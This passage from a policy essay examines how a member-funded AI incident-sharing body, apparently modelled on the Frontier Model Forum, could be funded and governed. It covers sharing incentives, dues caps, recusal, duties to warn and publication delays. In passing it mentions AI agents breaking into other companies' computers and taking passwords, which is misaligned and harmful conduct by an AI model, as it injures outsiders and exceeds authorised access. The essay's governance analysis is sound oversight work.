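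They also find that companies acting separately share less than they would if a host chose the amount that maximised their joint profits. But even a member-funded host that achieved this would produce less sharing than is best for society, because it would ignore part of the benefit to customers.

Part of the companies' gain comes from weaker price competition, which is awkward for AI developers already facing an antitrust suit. Gal-Or and Ghose found that society is still better off with some sharing than with none. They recommended legislation that would let members coordinate how much security information they share but bar them from colluding on prices.

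### Where AI developers break the assumptions

The hopeful results depend on *d* being positive, meaning that one company's sharing increases customers' confidence in the other. If *d* is negative and the two companies are alike, neither shares anything. Pooling jailbreaks probably reassures every developer's customers. But if a developer reveals that its agents broke into other companies' computers, customers may become more nervous about all AI agents, including competitors'.

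In the basic version of the model, security costs also do not grow with sales. Much of an AI developer's safety costs do, because the developer has to monitor each additional conversation or agent. Gal-Or and Ghose showed that in a variant with such costs, sharing lowers the rival's costs, so the rival can cut its prices. Both companies then have less reason to share, and the outcome looks more like ordinary free-riding.

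They also assumed that companies tell the truth about what they choose to share, and acknowledged that this might not hold without extra incentives. This is a large assumption for AI, because a developer can describe an incident accurately but leave out the worst part, as the chemical companies did with Maltoni's results, and other developers cannot run its unreleased model to check.

The two companies in the model are equally good at using what they learn, which is unlikely to be true of frontier developers. Gal-Or and Ghose's preliminary work suggested that the company better able to use shared information may invest less in security and share less than the other. If this is true of AI, a host could struggle to get contributions from the developer with the best safety team, whose reports the others most need.

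Finally, their measure of social benefit covers a single industry. They noted that a breach at a bank can hurt companies in other industries, and that a better measure would include this harm. Their measure would exclude Hugging Face and the owners of the German wiki unless they were customers, so the gap between what developers would choose to share and what the public needs is probably wider in AI.

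The model therefore supports exchanging jailbreaks more strongly than disclosing one's own failures, which matches what the Frontier Model Forum has reported so far. The model is still only theoretical. Gal-Or and Ghose called for studies of how much ISAC members actually share, but neither FS-ISAC nor the Forum publishes the figures such a study would need.

They also described how a government could correct the shortfall by paying each company a subsidy equal to the benefits that others receive from its sharing and investment, and recovering the money through a fixed tax. To set the right amounts, officials would need to know what those benefits are worth, which nobody can yet estimate for AI incidents. Governance rules are therefore a more practical place to start.

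### What a departure costs

In this example, which uses invented figures, a host spends $12 million a year, all of it from dues, and has $6 million in reserves, enough for six months. In one version, six members pay $2 million each. In the other, one member pays $4.8 million (40%) and the other five pay $1.44 million each.

| | One of six equal payers leaves | The 40% payer leaves |
|---|---|---|
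| Income lost each year | $2 million | $4.8 million |
| Share of the budget | 16.7% | 40% |
| Rise in the other members' dues needed to fill the gap | 20% | 67% |
| Time for which the reserves fill the gap | 36 months | 15 months |

The last row is the number of months of spending a host holds in reserve divided by the share of income it loses. A host with six months in reserve that loses a member paying 40% of its income can keep running for 15 months (6 ÷ 0.4), because the remaining members still pay 60% of its costs. That should be long enough to finish an inquiry into the departing member and look for new funding.

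If one of the $1.44 million payers left together with the 40% payer, the host's reserves would run out sooner, in about 11 and a half months. Members might well leave together if they thought the host had treated the 40% payer unfairly, or if they feared an inquiry themselves.

Reserves of this size are realistic even for a young body. Siviq's copy of the Frontier Model Forum's first tax return shows net assets equal to about 11 months of that year's spending, though the Forum had not yet received over half of the money. But a reserve cannot replace the incident reports that a departing member used to send.

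Voting rules can protect a member even when money does not. Suppose a board has four directors and a motion needs a majority of all seats, or three votes, to pass. If two directors vote for the motion and two abstain, it fails although nobody opposed it. The same motion would pass if only votes cast counted. TikTok's failed application to GIFCT fits this pattern of failure through abstention.

The problem is worse for expulsion. On a board of six, a majority of all seats is four, so expulsion fails if the accused company votes against it and two others abstain because they fear a precedent.

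### Rules about money

A cap on any member's share of the budget would reduce the threat of a large member leaving. With a 20% cap, the host in the example could lose its largest payer and cover the gap for 30 months. But six members splitting a budget must pay an average of 16.7% each, and a 10% cap would require at least ten members. To adopt a 10% cap, the Frontier Model Forum would have to admit more companies, find other income or spend less.

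A cap on what any one member can pay should do little to reduce candour, but it may reduce participation because smaller members have to pay whatever the largest one no longer can. None of the six bodies appears to have published a cap. FS-ISAC's broad membership achieves the same result without one, but it has thousands of firms to charge.

*Multi-year commitments* delay the loss but don't shrink it. If the 40% payer in the example had two years left on its contract when it announced it was leaving, the host would have 39 months to adjust. The contract would have to say that an expelled member still owes its remaining dues, since otherwise a company could escape them by getting itself expelled. FS-ISAC's more modest rule lets it keep the rest of an expelled member's annual fee.

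The three-year minimum commitment in the Forum's 2024 criteria is sensible for large companies, but it would deter a start-up that might not last that long. The commitments would also work better if they ended at different times. If the Forum's four founders accepted the same minimum when it opened in July 2023, all of them could have become free to leave in July 2026. No member has left, so nobody knows whether the rule would hold in a dispute.

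*Fee waivers* are the best supported of the eight rules considered here, because FS-ISAC grew after it made basic membership free. They do not reach everyone, as the low enrolment in MS-ISAC's statewide memberships shows. An AI host should therefore be able to warn a small developer that has never signed up.

Waivers need not reduce candour if recipients get finished warnings instead of other companies' raw reports. Serving 400 small developers at a hypothetical $3,000 each would cost $1.2 million, a tenth of the budget in the example. The large members might accept this cost more readily if some of the warnings prevented harm that their own models would otherwise cause.

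### Rules about votes

Independent directors could decide whether to admit a competitor or investigate a member without helping or hurting their own employer. The Forum's member companies hold six votes, so it would take seven independents to outvote them. A smaller change would be to give a committee of three independents the final say on admission, publication and discipline, and leave the budget and technical work to the companies.

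Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, so this kind of board can work where membership is compulsory. In a voluntary body, AI developers might reject the authority of outside directors, as INPO's founders feared utilities would, and might tell the board less. Having independent directors sign the same confidentiality agreement as the staff would partly address the second concern.

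It matters who chooses the independent directors. GIFCT's board periodically reviews and updates the membership of its advisory committee. That is tolerable for advisers, but it would be a serious weakness for people who had to judge the board's companies. Fixed terms of several years, with no reappointment, would give independent directors less reason to please the members.

*Recusal* means that a director with a conflict of interest does not vote. It is easy to adopt and would stop an accused company from voting on its own case. But it does not help if the host still counts the recused director's seat when setting the number of votes needed. In the expulsion example, the motion would still fail if the accused company recused itself, because it would have only three of the four votes required. The rule should require a majority of the votes cast by directors without a conflict, and a minimum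 number of voters so that one or two people cannot expel a company.

Directors without a conflict are also hard to identify on a board of rivals. If Meta and YouTube had stepped aside from TikTok's application because they compete with it for viewers, Microsoft and Twitter would have decided it. Almost every director of the Frontier Model Forum would have a conflict over an application from a new frontier developer. According to its tax return, the Forum requires certain people to disclose financial interests and family relations that could create conflicts. The return does not mention the interests of a director's employer, which are the main problem.

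Recusal should have little effect on candour and is unlikely to deter companies from joining. But none of the six bodies has publicly described a case in which recusal changed the result. It would probably work best alongside independent directors, who could still vote when all the companies had stepped aside.

### Rules about warnings and findings

A *duty to warn affected outsiders* is the most direct way to pass the admission test. It could apply whenever the host learns of serious harm, or a serious risk of it, to an organisation it can identify. For example, if a developer reported that its agents had taken passwords from a small software company, the host would have to contact that company within a day, whether or not the developer agreed.

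This could make developers less candid. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, the company complained that CERT had passed its reports to third parties, including potential competitors. A developer might similarly stop reporting to a host that spoke to outsiders without permission. The duty should therefore be narrow and known in advance. The host would tell the victim what it needs to defend itself, and would name the developer only if the victim could not protect itself otherwise.

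To act quickly, the host must accept incomplete information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause produce unreliable reports. A first warning need only list the affected systems, what to look for and whom to call. The Forum also points out that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them, so the host would need someone on duty at weekends.

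None of the six bodies has such a duty towards outsiders in general. INPO comes closest, because it must make sure that the regulator hears of certain faults. Since 2015, US intelligence agencies have had a duty to warn people when they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The agencies can protect their sources when giving a warning, and can withhold one that would put those sources in too much danger. This suggests that secrecy and a duty to warn can coexist. But a host relies on companies to volunteer information, so it has more to lose if a source becomes unhappy.

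A *publication right with a fixed delay* would let the host's staff publish a finding after, say, 90 days, even if the member objected. The delay would give the member time to fix the flaw and correct mistakes. This rule would most help the host meet the publication test.

Computer security groups have long set such deadlines. CERT's normal policy is to publish a software flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives makers 90 days. Google, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, therefore already imposes on other companies the kind of deadline the Forum could adopt. But neither example involves a body publishing against the wishes of companies that fund it, and MS-ISAC's short delays apply to general advisories, which members have little reason to oppose.

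Companies would probably share less as a result. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant suggested that lawyers and communications staff might approve sharing safety research with other labs when they would not approve publishing it. This is plausible, and it probably applies even more to incidents. The host could limit this effect by publishing only serious cases, and by describing what happened and what the company changed without including the working jailbreak. Some jailbreaks may have no complete fix after 90 days, so an independent person should be able to extend the delay for technical details. Disclosing that an incident occurred should not need an extension.

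Outside investigators would give the host evidence that members don't volunteer, which it needs for the discipline test. They would be little help if the host's board could rewrite their report, as the chemical association's committee did with the Michigan study, or if the member under investigation could limit their questions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

A better model is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Airlines and aircraft makers help it establish the facts, but the agency writes the analysis and conclusions itself. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. However, the agency can compel witnesses, and a member-funded host would need new legislation to gain that power or the same legal protection.

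A contract with members could give the host some of the powers it needs to investigate. Members would agree in advance to preserve their logs, let the host choose the investigators and give them access to the relevant staff. The host would also need to set money aside, because an inquiry should not depend on the companies under investigation voting for extra funds. If an inquiry cost $600,000, an invented figure, one a year would take 5% of the budget in the example.

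Some companies might refuse to join on these terms, and a member could still break its promise. A financial penalty would hardly matter to a company the size of Google or Microsoft, but publicly naming a member that refused access might matter more. The members would have to authorise this before any of them knew who would be named, since the Forum argues that institutions will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces everyone to react.
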